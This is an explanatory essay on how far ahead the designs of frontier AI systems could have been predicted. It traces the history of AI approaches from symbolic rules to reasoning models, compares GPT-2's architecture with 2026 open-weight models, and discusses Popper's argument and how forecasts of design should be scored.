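# How far in advance the designs of frontier AI systems could be foreseen

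## The question and the technical terms it needs

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers must make assumptions about how those systems will work. The design of an AI system is how its makers build it, including how it gets its abilities and what tools surround it in use. A frontier system is one of the most capable AI systems at a given date.

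Someone who took up this work in 2005 had little earlier research to guide them. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded to build safe advanced AI, was five years old, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford that same year. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, recounts that its thinkers pictured advanced AI as a rational agent acting to maximise expected value. AI research at large was moving the same way. Bostrom defined superintelligence only by its abilities and left open how it would be built, but he too worked out its dangers by treating it as a maximiser.

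The most capable AI systems of 2026 are very large neural networks whose training began with predicting text. How close could a careful person have come to predicting this design in 2005? Researchers today have fourteen years of deep learning to look back on. Does that help them predict the systems of the 2030s more accurately, or does it only make them more confident?

The *foresight discount* is the share of value that safety research loses when researchers do it before they know the design of the systems it concerns. It rests on an argument the philosopher Toby Ord made for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, that we are nearsighted about the future and see a threat's form less clearly the further away it is.

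### How a machine completes a sentence

Judging guesses about AI designs requires some knowledge of those designs, which one small task can introduce. A system receives the words "The keys to the old wooden cabinet" and must supply the next word. An English speaker would choose "are" rather than "is" because the verb agrees with "keys", even though "cabinet" is nearer.

A *symbolic* system does this with rules that people write by hand. Its programmers enter a dictionary in which "keys" is a plural noun and "cabinet" a singular one, a rule that finds the main noun of the subject, and a rule that makes the verb agree with it. The program applies the rules in order and prints "are", and anyone can see why by reading them. The next word is harder because choosing it requires facts about keys, such as that they can be missing or rusty but not asleep, and people have to write down such facts for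 keys and for everything else.

A *neural network* is a long calculation laid out in layers of simple units, and it contains no such rules. The words enter as lists of numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A "deep" network has many layers. The last layer produces a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The weights, also called parameters, determine what the network does with a given input. Before training they are random, so the network gives "are" about the same probability as "zebra".

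*Gradient descent* is the usual method for setting the weights. Take a printed text, in which the right next word stands on the page. The network's error on that word, its loss, is

L = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the network gave to the right word. If "are" received 2 per cent, the loss is about 3.9; at 50 per cent it would be about 0.7. Calculus supplies, for each weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Training then moves every weight a small step the other way:

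w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. One step changes almost nothing. After a great many steps over a great deal of text, the network gives "are" a high probability, though nobody ever told it what a plural is. Whatever regularities help with prediction end up somewhere in the weights, in a form that people cannot simply read.

Networks come in families, which differ in how their units connect. A *recurrent network* reads words one at a time and updates its state, a list of numbers that represents everything read so far. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes the state at each position as a function of the previous state and the word at that position. In the example, the network reads five more words between "keys" and the blank, and the state has to retain the fact that the subject is plural through all five updates. Researchers designed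 the best-known recurrent network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), to retain such facts for longer. Recurrent networks are also slow to train, because the computer cannot start on the seventh word until it has finished the sixth.

When the network fills in the blank, *attention* lets it draw directly on any earlier word, with learned weights for how much each one matters. "Keys" is then one step away, no matter how many adjectives come between. At first, engineers mostly added attention to recurrent networks. In the *transformer*, Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and kept the attention, which let a computer work on all the positions of a training text at once.

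*Next-token pretraining* is the sentence-completion task on an enormous scale. The developer runs gradient descent over a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and the target is always the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Predicting it involves grammar in a sentence about keys, geography in one that begins "The capital of Mongolia is", and arithmetic in the last line of a worked sum. Burden describes two ways of using the resulting model. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it again, much more briefly, on a particular task. In prompting, the weights stay the same, and the user puts instructions or a few examples before the blank.

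*Reinforcement learning* trains a system with scores instead of right answers. The system tries something and receives a number, called the reward. Training then makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. A developer who wants helpful completions can have the model write several, have people or a program score them, and adjust the weights to make the better ones more likely. The method suits games especially well because a win is an unambiguous score.

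A *reasoning model* is a language model that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers. For example, a model might have to complete the sentence "The cabinet held 17 keys; Anna took 9 and brought back 4, so it now holds". A model that answers at once has to produce the number without writing out any steps. A reasoning model first writes that 17 less 9 leaves 8, and that 8 and 4 make 12, then fills the blank. During training, a program can check the final number and reward the attempts that got it right, so no person has to write out the steps.

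### What was dominant, and when

The periods below overlap, and their boundaries are rough. The "dominant" approach is the one behind the most capable or most prominent systems of the time, which was not always the one most researchers used.

| Period | Dominant approach | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s to 1970s | Symbolic AI: hand-written rules, and search through possible moves or proofs | The Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave the field its name |
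| 1980s | Expert systems: symbolic programs with hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from specialists | XCON, which configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation from 1980 |
| 1990s to 2011 | Statistical learning: fairly simple models fitted to data, usually through features that people chose | Support vector machines; translation systems built on counts of phrases |
| 2012 to 2017 | Deep neural networks, convolutional for images and recurrent for text | The ImageNet result (2012); AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol (March 2016); the transformer paper (June 2017) |
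| 2018 to 2022 | Transformers pretrained on text | GPT-3 (May 2020) |
| Late 2022 to 2024 | The same, with reinforcement learning from human ratings | ChatGPT (November 2022) |
| Late 2024 to late 2026 | Reasoning models | o1 (September 2024); Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |

A researcher in 2005 fits the third row. By then the textbooks covered neural networks, gradient descent, recurrent networks and reinforcement learning. The idea of a language model was even older, and Burden traces it to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The transformer did not exist yet, but a good part of predicting future designs was guessing which of several known methods would prevail. Judging by results at the time, neural networks did not look like the most likely one.

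### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest on it. In the classification task, a program had to name the object in each photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. Each photograph had only one label, but one labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, so the rules allowed five guesses and accepted a match on any of them. The score, called the top-5 error, is the share of test photographs for which none of the five guesses matched the label.

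The first two winners used the standard statistical learning methods of the time. The NEC team of 2010 computed hand-designed features such as SIFT, which describes the pattern of light and dark around a point in the image. It fed them to a support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary between classes. Its top-5 error was 28.2 per cent. A team from Xerox's European research centre won in 2011 with a related approach and an error of 25.8 per cent.

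In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet competition under the team name SuperVision, with a deep convolutional network that became famous as AlexNet. A convolutional network slides the same small set of weights across the whole image, so that a detector for a curved edge, for example, works wherever the edge appears. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and took the raw colour values of the pixels as input, with no hand-designed features. The team trained it on graphics processors and used a new technique called dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them.

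AlexNet's top-5 error was 16.4 per cent. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that still used hand-designed features, had 26.2 per cent. Accounts of the contest often give AlexNet's figure as 15.3 per cent, but the Toronto team got that result with entries trained on extra ImageNet pictures. On the supplied data alone, the gap is 9.8 percentage points. The winning error had fallen by only 2.4 points the year before. Comparisons between years are less exact than those within one, but the jump is hard to see as a continuation of earlier progress.

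*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest, calls 2012 a "turning point". The field changed its method within about a year of one result, with the vast majority of teams in 2013 using deep convolutional networks. Clarifai won that year with an error of 11.7 per cent, and Google's GoogLeNet reduced the error to 6.7 per cent in 2014.

The contest involved only photographs, so its result settled nothing about language or planning. The winning idea, neural networks, was already decades old. Burden attributes the change to computers becoming fast enough to make these networks large and deep. If so, a forecaster in 2005 would have needed a view about computing power at least as much as about algorithms.

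### From AlexNet to the systems of autumn 2026

Frontier AI developed through models trained on text, but someone guessing in 2016 could reasonably have expected it to develop through agents that learn by playing games. That year AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. It combined deep networks with reinforcement learning and a search through possible moves.

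GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. It was trained only to predict the next word, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen writes that he had expected the gains from size to be tailing off by then, and he calls the model's architecture obsolete. The design had changed very little, yet the result surprised even someone who followed the field closely. In a chapter that appeared in 2023, Burden still judged such models to be of little general use for practical tasks.

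ChatGPT let people chat with a model of this kind that had been further trained by reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its answers. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. Two years later, reasoning was a standard part of the product. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cannot switch it off. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, a day before Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 then passed Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, with a score of 65. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's new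 frontier model.

Much of the recipe for modern systems is old. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques in a modern system are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He has inside knowledge of one company and is promoting a proposal that all developers report how well their models predict. But he also published the log-perplexity (the average, over a test text, of the loss L defined above) of 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, find that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since,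 some seven times faster.

Pachocki concedes that this measure misses some gains in capability. Mint's *Explained* reports his point that letting a model reason step by step drastically raises its capabilities without improving its perplexity. The flat stretch of the curve therefore includes the years when reasoning models arrived, and a forecaster who watched only pretraining would have missed those models.

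## Which features of AI design have stayed the same since 2012

In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Sebastian Raschka (2025) notes that the leading open-weight models of 2024 and 2025, whose weights anyone can download, are still structurally similar to GPT-2 from 2019. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model in which about three quarters of the layers do not use GPT-2's kind of attention. The claims that AI architecture is stable and that it keeps changing can therefore both be right if they refer to different parts of the design.

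### Five levels, with a test for each

The *learning paradigm* is how a system gets its abilities. Since 2012, the paradigm has been to train large neural networks with gradient descent. It would count as changed if the most capable systems got most of their abilities in some other way, such as from rules that people write.

The *training recipe* is the series of training stages and the objective of each. ChatGPT's training, for example, added a stage of reinforcement learning from human ratings. The recipe counts as changed when developers add, drop or replace a stage or an objective and models trained the old way can no longer compete.

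The *network family* is the type of network, defined by how information moves through it. For example, recurrent networks carry information in a running state, while transformers use attention. The family has changed when frontier networks no longer depend on the operation that defined the old family.

A *component* is a replaceable part inside a family, such as the function each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. A component has changed when most frontier networks use a different part in its place but keep the family's defining operation.

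*System design* is what developers build around the trained network, including tools, memory, search and other agents. It counts as changed when the standard way of running a frontier model includes something new that an engineer could remove without changing the weights.

All five tests concern what most frontier systems do, so one promising paper or one unusual model is not enough. The table applies them at five dates. The last column counts how many times the level changed from one date to the next, so the maximum is four.

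| Level | 2012 | 2017 | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning paradigm | Large neural networks trained with gradient descent | Same | Same | Same | Same | 0 |
| Training recipe | Learning from labelled examples | Same, with reinforcement learning for games | Next-token pretraining | Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human ratings | Pretraining, fine-tuning, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning and tool use | 3 |
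| Network family | Convolutional | Convolutional for images, recurrent for text | Transformer | Transformer | Transformer, with some hybrids | 1 |
| Component | ReLU units, dropout | Batch normalisation; attention added to recurrent networks | GELU units, LayerNorm, learned positions | Gated units, RMSNorm, rotary positions | Mixtures of experts; compressed, sparse or linear attention | 4 |
| System design | One network gives one answer | Same, with search in game programs | A prompt with instructions or examples | A chat product with its first tools | Agents that work with tools for long stretches, sometimes in groups | 3 |

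In 2012 deep networks had beaten other methods only in image recognition, so for language the present paradigm is a few years younger than the zero in the first row suggests. The four in the component row understates how much developers changed, because a gap counts once no matter how many parts they replaced in it. Raschka's *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* describes seven such changes between GPT-2 and gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025.

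### GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, part by part

GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion, roughly a thousand times as many. The company's paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that the model retains the transformer architecture.

Attention is the part that makes both models transformers. GPT-2 keeps an entry for every token it has read, and each entry holds two lists of numbers, k for matching and v for content. To process token t, the network forms a third list, the query q, and computes (leaving out a scaling constant)

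o_t = Σ_s a_ts v_s, where a_ts = exp(q_t · k_s) / Σ_r exp(q_t · k_r).

Here s and r run over the tokens up to and including t. An entry that matches the query well contributes a large share of its content to the output. The amount of computation grows quickly with length, since a text of n tokens requires about n²/2 matches in each layer, or 500 billion for a million tokens. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, which Gwern calls one of its most frustrating limitations.

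DeepSeek-V4-Pro can read a million tokens by alternating two forms of attention that take less computation than the standard form. The first merges the entries of every four tokens into one, which leaves 250,000 entries at a million tokens. A quick scoring step then picks the 1,024 merged entries that best fit the query, and the network reads only those. The second merges the entries of every 128 tokens, which leaves about 7,800, and the network reads them all. Both forms also keep the latest 128 tokens unmerged. In the sentence about the old wooden cabinet, the network could therefore still reach "keys" directly in one step, but a word from 50,000 tokens earlier is available only as part of a merged entry.

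DeepSeek reports that at this length V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much computation per token and 10 per cent as much attention memory as the company's previous model, V3.2. But restricting attention to certain tokens is an older idea. Raschka found in the GPT-3 paper that some of the model's layers already limited attention to nearby tokens.

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a network needs some way to encode position. GPT-2 learned a separate list of numbers for each position and added it to the token's own numbers. Most newer models use rotary encoding, which dates from 2021 and spread after Meta's Llama adopted it in 2023. It rotates the query and the matching list by an angle proportional to their positions i and j. If R(θ) is a rotation by θ, then

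(R(iθ) q) · (R(jθ) k) = q · R((j − i)θ) k,

so the match depends only on the distance between the two tokens. "Keys" stands five places before "cabinet" whether the sentence opens a document or comes in the middle, and the network can treat the two cases alike. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rotates only the last 64 of the 512 numbers in each list.

Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network from growing or shrinking too much as they pass through the layers. GPT-2 used LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a list and divides by its standard deviation, so that (1, 3) becomes (−1, 1). DeepSeek uses RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root of the mean square, so that the same list becomes roughly (0.45, 1.34). According to Raschka, developers switched because RMSNorm takes less computation on graphics processors.

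After attention, each layer of GPT-2 sends every token through the same small feed-forward network. A layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 385 such networks, called experts. One of them handles every token, and a router chooses six of the other 384 for each token, except in the first three layers, where a fixed formula chooses them based on the token's identity. This arrangement, called a *mixture of experts*, lets the model use only 49 billion of its parameters, about 3 per cent, for each token.

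DeepSeek even rebuilt the connections between layers. In GPT-2, each layer adds its result to a running total: x becomes x + F(x), where F stands for the layer's calculation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro carries four such totals side by side, and the rule for the set X is

X becomes B X + C F(A X).

A selects what the layer reads, C distributes its result, and B mixes the four totals. DeepSeek restricts B to matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one. The mixing then cannot amplify the signal as it passes through 61 layers. Such amplification had made training unstable in an earlier version of the idea. With a single total, and A and C set to one, the rule is the same as GPT-2's.

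GPT-2's training had one stage, next-token prediction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training began the same way, on 33 trillion tokens, with a small added objective of predicting one token further ahead. DeepSeek then trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, by fine-tuning it on examples and applying reinforcement learning. For tasks without a checkable answer, the model itself graded attempts against a written rubric, replacing a scoring model trained on many human ratings.

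The last stage, *distillation*, combined the specialists into one model. The final model writes its own answers, and training pulls its probabilities towards those the specialists would have given, by minimising

Σ_i w_i D(π ‖ π_i),

where π is the final model's distribution, π_i is that of specialist i, w_i is the weight on that specialist, and D measures how far apart two distributions are. For V3.2, DeepSeek had used a round of mixed reinforcement learning at this point.

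DeepSeek also trained most of the network with Muon, a newer optimiser (the formula that turns slopes into changes of weights). An optimiser fits none of the five levels well, because it is not part of the network and does not add a training stage. Muon is still a form of gradient descent.

The paradigm and the family are therefore the same in both models. So is the general layout, in which each layer has attention followed by a feed-forward part. But nearly every component differs, and the recipe has grown from one stage to several. Raschka calls the component changes "minor refinements", and some evidence supports him on output quality. He thinks the gains from newer unit functions are often within the margin of error, and Google's tests found that limiting some layers to nearby tokens made little difference. The changes have a large effect on the computing resources a model needs. DeepSeek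 says that at a million tokens, V4 needs about 2 per cent of the attention memory that a common recent design would need.

### Mixtures of experts

Mixtures of experts leave attention unchanged and replace the feed-forward part, so by the tests above they are a change of component. People resist that label because the part is so big. Raschka notes that the experts hold more than 90 per cent of the parameters in most of these models. Dubach, in the blog essay *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, calls the technique arguably the biggest practical advance since the transformer, though he agrees that it does not replace the transformer. The level of a change is a poor guide to its importance, since replacing a component can determine which models a company can afford to run.

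*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a more unusual design. Its 40 layers form two halves, and most prompt tokens skip most of the computation in the second half. The model activates 8 billion parameters per token when processing the prompt and 16 billion when generating output. This changes the path tokens take through the whole stack, which is a larger change than replacing one component. But all 40 layers are transformer layers and still use attention, so the model remains in the transformer family.

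### Hybrids with linear attention

Kimi K3 is the hardest of these models to classify. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. The company attributes this gain to two architectural changes, together with sparser experts and better training. One of the two changes is Kimi Delta Attention, a form of *linear attention*.

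Linear attention starts from the formula for ordinary attention and drops the exponential and the division. The output is then Σ_s (q_t · k_s) v_s, and simple algebra allows a regrouping:

Σ_s (q_t · k_s) v_s = (Σ_s v_s k_sᵀ) q_t.

The bracket on the right does not contain the query. The network can compute it once, as a single matrix M, and add one term for each new token:

M_t = M_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ.

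Unlike standard attention, Kimi Delta Attention doesn't have to keep an entry for every token. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the matrix in K3 measures 128 by 128, so it holds 16,384 numbers whether the model has read ten words or a million. Learned gates control how the matrix's old contents fade.

The left side of the equation looks like attention, with a query matched against every earlier token. The right side is a running state, as in a recurrent neural network (RNN). Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* describes its design as having "finite-state RNN memory". The ambiguity goes back to at least 2020, the year of a paper titled "Transformers are RNNs", which Gwern includes in a catalogue of attempts to make attention more efficient.

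K3 still uses ordinary attention in 24 layers. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists it in every fourth layer and in layer 93, all without position encoding. K3 is still a transformer by the test of dependence, although going by the majority of its layers would make it a recurrent network with some attention added. Moonshot would probably not have kept these attention layers, whose memory grows with every token, if the model worked as well without them. The test of dependence seems better for judging foresight, because a forecaster who expected attention to remain essential was right about K3.

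*State-space* layers raise the same problem. They also carry a fixed-size state through the text, and they update it with a rule borrowed from control theory. Dubach reports that AI21's Jamba model has seven state-space layers for each attention layer, and that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer.

Hybrids have become much more competitive since 2023, when Gwern judged that no variant had superseded standard transformers in more than a few niches. In August 2025, the best hybrid Raschka could find on LM Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, was 22nd. Less than a year later, Moonshot reported test results in which its hybrid trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot ran those tests itself, but the result makes it harder to treat hybrids as a sideline. DeepSeek's 2026 models still use attention in every layer, so on the public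 evidence hybrids are not yet dominant. The count of one for the network family holds under either classification of K3.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills in many at a time over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right. During training, the developer hides random words in a text and the network learns to restore them from the words on both sides. Dubach mentions LLaDA, a model of 8 billion parameters that performs about as well as Meta's Llama 3 of the same size, and Google's Gemini Diffusion, which produced 1,479 tokens a second.

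The diffusion language model LLaDA uses a transformer, though Raschka discusses diffusion models, along with state-space models, as possible alternatives to the transformer. LLaDA differs from ordinary transformers in its training objective and the order in which it produces words, so a switch to diffusion would change the training recipe but could keep the transformer. Frontier systems have not made this switch, and in 2025 Raschka knew of no evidence that diffusion or state-space models perform as well as ordinary transformers at large scale.

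### One model or many agents

Moonshot describes K3 analysing 391 gravitational-wave events with more than 20 subagents working at once. Each subagent is another running copy of a model with its own part of the job. The network and its weights can be exactly the same whether there are twenty copies or several hundred, with only the system design changing. An engineer who studies networks would see no change, but for someone who wants to know what the whole system will do, having a group of copies that divide up work and pass messages may be the largest change in the table.

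The boundary between the model and the software around it has also become less clear. Codepointer reports that K3's reinforcement learning ran inside 51 million small virtual machines, where the model practised using tools. Moonshot warns that K3's output quality may become highly unstable if the surrounding software fails to pass its earlier reasoning back to it. An engineer can still remove that software without changing the weights, but the weights were trained with it in place, so a change to the system's design can now require a change to the training recipe.

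### How much of this holds for closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish full designs of their leading models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The procedure may involve one language model or several. A user cannot tell how many networks produced an answer or what kind of attention they used.

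OpenAI's gpt-oss is the most direct evidence of a closed laboratory's design preferences. Raschka found nothing unusual in it at first glance and judged it very similar to Alibaba's Qwen3. He suspects that the big developers share one basic architecture partly because staff move between them, though he calls this pure speculation. However, the larger gpt-oss model has only about 120 billion parameters, and OpenAI chose which techniques to reveal in it.

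Performance is less direct evidence. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that an open model with 375 billion parameters beat two versions of GPT-5.6 on a test of agents in banking. The same model was well behind closed ones on expert-level science. DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months. These results show that a known design is enough to get close to the closed models, but they cannot show that the closed models share it. The remaining gap might come from more computing power, better data or a component that no outsider has seen.

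Dubach cites a survey by Fichtl and colleagues that found only transformers among the ten best models on each major benchmark. For closed models, such a survey has to rely on what the developers disclose.

Outsiders should therefore be more confident about some levels of the design than others. They can observe much of the system design by using the products. The learning paradigm is also fairly safe to infer, since Pachocki's account of OpenAI's models describes large networks trained to predict text. Outsiders know much less about the family and the components. OpenAI's published loss curve did start to fall faster, which a move to a new kind of network in 2026 might explain, but more computing power or better data would have had the same effect.

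## What it takes to have foreseen a design

The claim that people foresaw deep learning can mean that somebody foresaw it, that the field as a whole expected it, or that a well-informed person could have foreseen it from the evidence then available. One dated statement is enough to show that somebody foresaw a design. To show that the field expected it, a historian needs surveys, textbooks or a record of what researchers chose to work on. It is harder to show that a well-informed person could have foreseen it, because the historian must judge how strongly the evidence of the time favoured the design over its rivals, and perhaps nobody made that judgement then.

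Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presumably thought a deep network had a good chance in the 2012 ImageNet contest, since they entered one. Most of their rivals evidently did not, and they switched to deep networks only after seeing one win. Whether someone outside Toronto should have bet on a deep network in 2011 is a separate question, which depends on what earlier work with neural networks and graphics processors had already shown.

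A field can also agree on something false. In 1970 the AI researcher Donald Michie reported that a poll of his colleagues the year before had found "fair agreement that the chief obstacles are not hardware limitations". Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that the success of deep learning makes it clear that hardware was a huge limitation, and estimates that the computing resources of the time fell short by at least a factor of a million.

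The foresight discount depends mostly on what a well-informed person could have known. A safety researcher in 2026 can weigh the evidence about future designs or follow the majority of her field, but she cannot follow the one forecaster who will turn out to be right, because she does not yet know who that is.

### What will work, and when

Forecasters of technology are often right about what will eventually work but wrong about when. Gwern's example is virtual reality, which people thought of in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and screens were good enough. Jaron Lanier, who tried to sell early versions, blames the cost of components such as sensors, displays and batteries. Then the parts became cheap and hardly anyone noticed. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the headset company Oculus, says somebody could have built his first product in mid-2008 for about $500.

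Gwern argues that this kind of knowledge is largely useless to the people who have it. A company that launches too early fails, and one that waits is likely to be beaten by a competitor. Even certainty would not help much. An investor who knew in 2000 that the founder of the most successful social network would be worth at least $10 billion in 2010 could not have bought shares in Facebook, which did not exist yet, and would not have known which existing companies to avoid.

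Safety researchers are in a somewhat better position than investors, who can go bankrupt by being too early. Other people can still take up a paper published ten years early when the systems arrive. But researchers need to know roughly when that will be. Someone who decided in 1990 that neural networks would eventually become the dominant approach was right, but for the next 22 years most of the leading systems worked in other ways. If she had also expected dangerous AI by 2000, her correct belief about neural networks would have led her to study the wrong systems.

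It is also easier to foresee that a technology will arrive than to foresee its design. A technology has to succeed in only one way, whereas to fail it must fail in every way, as Gwern, in *Technology Forecasting*, points out. Critics tend to pick one method, find a real flaw in it and conclude that the goal is out of reach. The weaknesses of expert systems were a good argument against expert systems, but other routes to artificial intelligence remained open. Suppose there are five independent approaches to some goal and each has a 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

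1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67,

yet anyone who names a particular approach will probably be wrong. Adding more approaches makes success more likely and its form harder to guess. A person who correctly predicted powerful AI may therefore have had no idea how it would work.

In the same essay, Gwern calls a timing error of 20 years minor "in the grand scheme of things". That seems fair for predicting whether a technology will ever exist, but it is too generous for predicting designs, since statistical learning was still the dominant approach 20 years before OpenAI released o1.

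### Popper's argument against predicting knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that some forecasts are impossible in principle. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked what he called historicism, the belief that there are laws of historical development from which people can predict the future. Marx was one of his main targets. The blog post Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the preface's argument, which in slightly shortened form runs as follows:

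1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is misconceived.

Few people would dispute step 1. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates it with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the population trends and farming methods of his day and could not know what people would later learn about growing food. The step is at least as plausible for AI designs. Still, which designs succeed depends on the price of computing power and the amount of available data, not only on knowledge.

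The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper's reason for it is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. He admitted that this was not a logical proof, but said he had a formal proof elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

*Popper and the Course of History*, an article in the libertarian Mises Institute's Mises Wire, objects that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows it now, but that does not show that there is any such knowledge, or how much of it there is. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his students that they will miss some exam questions because they cannot know the answers to questions they don't know the answers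 to. His reason does not show that the exam contains any such questions. The article still accepts that history will probably bring a great deal that nobody anticipated. The objection defeats Popper's claim to have shown the point "for strictly logical reasons", but not his practical point that a forecaster cannot name an idea that nobody has had.

Step 3 follows only if it means the whole course of history. Popper himself wrote that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them. He did not object to conditional predictions, which state what will happen if certain conditions hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his view that astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repeats itself. Popper also warned against treating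 a trend as a law, since a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. His warning applies to anyone who forecasts AI from the growth of computing power, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did. "If networks get a thousand times more computing power, they will beat hand-designed features" is a conditional prediction. It becomes a forecast only if one also assumes that the trend in computing power will continue.

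Steps 4 and 5 concern grand theories of history, and a forecast about AI designs needs no such theory.

### Designs whose ingredients were already in print

The argument seems weaker for designs that needed no new idea. AlexNet came close, since it mostly combined known methods with faster computers. GPT-3 is a clearer example because it was essentially a larger GPT-2. In 2019 anyone could have asked what would happen if OpenAI made GPT-2 a hundred times larger.

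A defender of Popper could correctly reply that the success of GPT-3 was itself new knowledge, which nobody had until OpenAI trained the model. But a forecaster who can describe an experiment can estimate how likely each result is without knowing the outcome, and can improve her estimate with evidence such as how smaller models behaved. She cannot do this for an idea that nobody has had, because she cannot include it among the possibilities.

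A forecaster can still leave room for a method she cannot describe. In 2005 she might have given 30 per cent to "a method that nobody has published yet". The right learning paradigm was already on the list by name, but the transformer did not exist, so she would have had to count the right network family under the 30 per cent. She could have been well calibrated and still have had nothing specific to study. Popper's point therefore matters more for network families and components than for the paradigm.

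Forecasts can also affect the events they predict. McDonough notes that capitalists could read Marx and change their practices to prevent the revolution he predicted. In AI, forecasts may often help to bring about what they predict, because companies persuaded that larger networks will work better spend money on building them.

### How to score a forecast

To score a forecast of a design, one needs to know what the forecaster predicted, by what date, and with what probability. Suppose that in 2005 somebody had asked two researchers which approach would be behind the most capable AI systems of 2020. One gives neural networks 20 per cent and the other gives them 5 per cent. Both consider neural networks unlikely, and in everyday speech neither of them predicted the outcome. But the first did better, by a likelihood ratio of

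0.20 / 0.05 = 4.

An observer who began with even odds on which researcher understood the field better should now favour the first by 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The loss formula for neural networks, L = −ln p, gives the same comparison. The first researcher's loss is −ln 0.20 = 1.61 and the second's is −ln 0.05 = 3.00, a difference of ln 4. If neural networks had failed, the second would have done better, but only by a ratio of 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. One question is weak evidence either way, but three independent questions with a ratio of 4 each would give a combined ratio of 64, which is hard to attribute to chance.

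The prediction also has to be specific. Mises Wire mentions people at the beginning of the twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to make a set. They foresaw a product but not its design, as did anyone who predicted machines that hold conversations. A forecast of a design should state which level it concerns, because narrower claims should get lower probabilities. If a forecaster gives neural networks a 20 per cent chance of becoming the dominant approach, and a particular family of networks a 10 per cent chance if they do, the forecast for that family is only 2 per cent. The two forecasts are consistent, so it only makes sense to compare forecasters on the same question.

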